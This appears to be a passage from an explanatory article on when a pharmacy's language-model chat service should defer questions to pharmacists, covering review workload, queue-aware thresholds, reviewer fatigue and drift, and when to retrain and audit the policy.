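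All 20 reviewers became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than they or the model did alone. They were more willing to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply giving in. But the study had no group that got a second look without the reasons, so some of the improvement may have come from learning that the model disagreed. Reviewers who agreed with the model saw no guidance, so it couldn't correct errors they shared with the model.

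As in Everett and colleagues' trial, the first answer is still blind, so a pharmacy that used this order could keep it as data.

### Limited time

Suppose the chat service grows to 10,000 questions a day. At 90% coverage and five minutes per review, the 1,000 deferred questions take about 83 hours, or a full day's work for 12 pharmacists. If coverage falls to 88%, the total rises to 100 hours. Reviewing a random 1% of the answered questions would add 7.5 hours.

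When pharmacists fall behind, each new deferral also delays the questions after it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of a review. In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and every question in the queue costs 0.03 for each round it waits. One question arrives per round, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. Their formulas imply that if *n* questions are waiting when the last one of the day arrives, deferring it adds a waiting cost of:

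0.03 × ((*n* + 1)/0.35 − 1)

This is 0.06 with an empty queue, 0.40 with four questions waiting and 0.66 with seven. Since the experts in the model are always right, the system should defer only if the language model's chance of being right is below 0.69, 0.35 or 0.09 respectively. Earlier in the day, the threshold tends to be lower still because later questions may have to wait behind the deferred one. A fixed threshold would keep adding to the pharmacists' queue even when it was already long.

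Saketos and colleagues also let the system learn how far to trust the language model while the system runs. It gets feedback on an answer only after it defers the question and an expert reviews it. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions at some level of confidence. There is an 8% chance that its first five reviewed answers at that level are all correct. A system that then estimated the model's accuracy at 100% would stop deferring such questions, so it would get no more reviews to correct the estimate. Their method avoids this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy that starts at zero and rises as evidence comes in.

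They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions with two small Qwen models. They measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and taking the share that agreed. On the medical questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the model's accuracy had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of their best version. Excess cost is the cost above that of a policy that knew the true accuracies. On mathematics, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, the same simple policy was competitive.

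The assumption that experts are always right remains a serious limitation, because it again treats shared errors as correct answers.

### Reviewers who change

Pharmacists' accuracy also varies during the day. Mou and Wynn cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% by late morning. A policy that used the daily average would defer too little at eight o'clock and too much at noon.

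Mou and Wynn gave their deferral policy two more inputs, the reviewer's position in her session and whether she was right on the last deferred case. They tested it with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people labelling small photographs. Combined accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first reviewer, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when they replayed the three people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

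Most of the benefit came from timing, since withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers reduced it by at most 0.36 points. A pharmacy could therefore start with a table of accuracy by hour of the shift, which needs no neural network. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. A typical pharmacy would probably see smaller gains, because the photograph test used people from a group whose accuracy had changed unusually much, and the researchers exaggerated the drift in a second test, on X-rays, to make the methods easier to compare.

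A policy can tire the reviewer by deferring too many cases. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a simulated expert improves during a warm-up and then gets worse as the workload grows, and only deferred cases add to that workload. If real reviewers tire the same way, a needless deferral in the morning takes five minutes and also makes a later answer slightly less reliable. No one appears to have tested such a policy with working professionals.

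A system that rarely defers to a tired expert also can't detect when she has recovered, as Mou and Wynn note. The random share of deferrals helps here too, because it keeps sending some questions to every pharmacist on duty. For a new pharmacist, the policy can use her colleagues' average accuracy until she has answered enough questions.

### When to retrain

The pharmacy can handle some changes without retraining the policy. If the cost of a review goes up or a queue builds, it only has to move the threshold. If a pharmacist leaves, it has to re-estimate *b*. It needs to retrain the policy when the set of risky questions changes.

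The most obvious time to test the policy again is when the language model gets a new version. Before the new version answers any patients, the pharmacy should run it on the stored questions. This takes no expert time, because the pharmacy can reuse the pharmacists' blind answers and the panel's verdicts. New medical guidance does take expert time, because it can make some old answers and verdicts wrong, and the pharmacy then has to collect those again.

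Gradual changes are harder to spot. One warning sign is a change in coverage while the policy and its threshold stay the same, which means that patients are asking different questions. Another is a rise in disagreements within the random share. If the service normally answers 9,000 questions a day, a 1% check yields 630 pairs of blind answers a week. If the model and the pharmacists usually disagree on 5% of these, the pharmacy should expect about 32 disagreements, and more than 42 would be unusual. A panel would then have to find out whether the model or the pharmacists had got worse. A sharp fall is also worth investigating, because the pharmacists may have started to consult a similar model.

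The random share also provides a test set for the next policy. After ten weeks, the pharmacy would have 6,300 randomly chosen questions with both answers. It could combine these with a random sample of the deferred questions, weighted to match their share of all questions.
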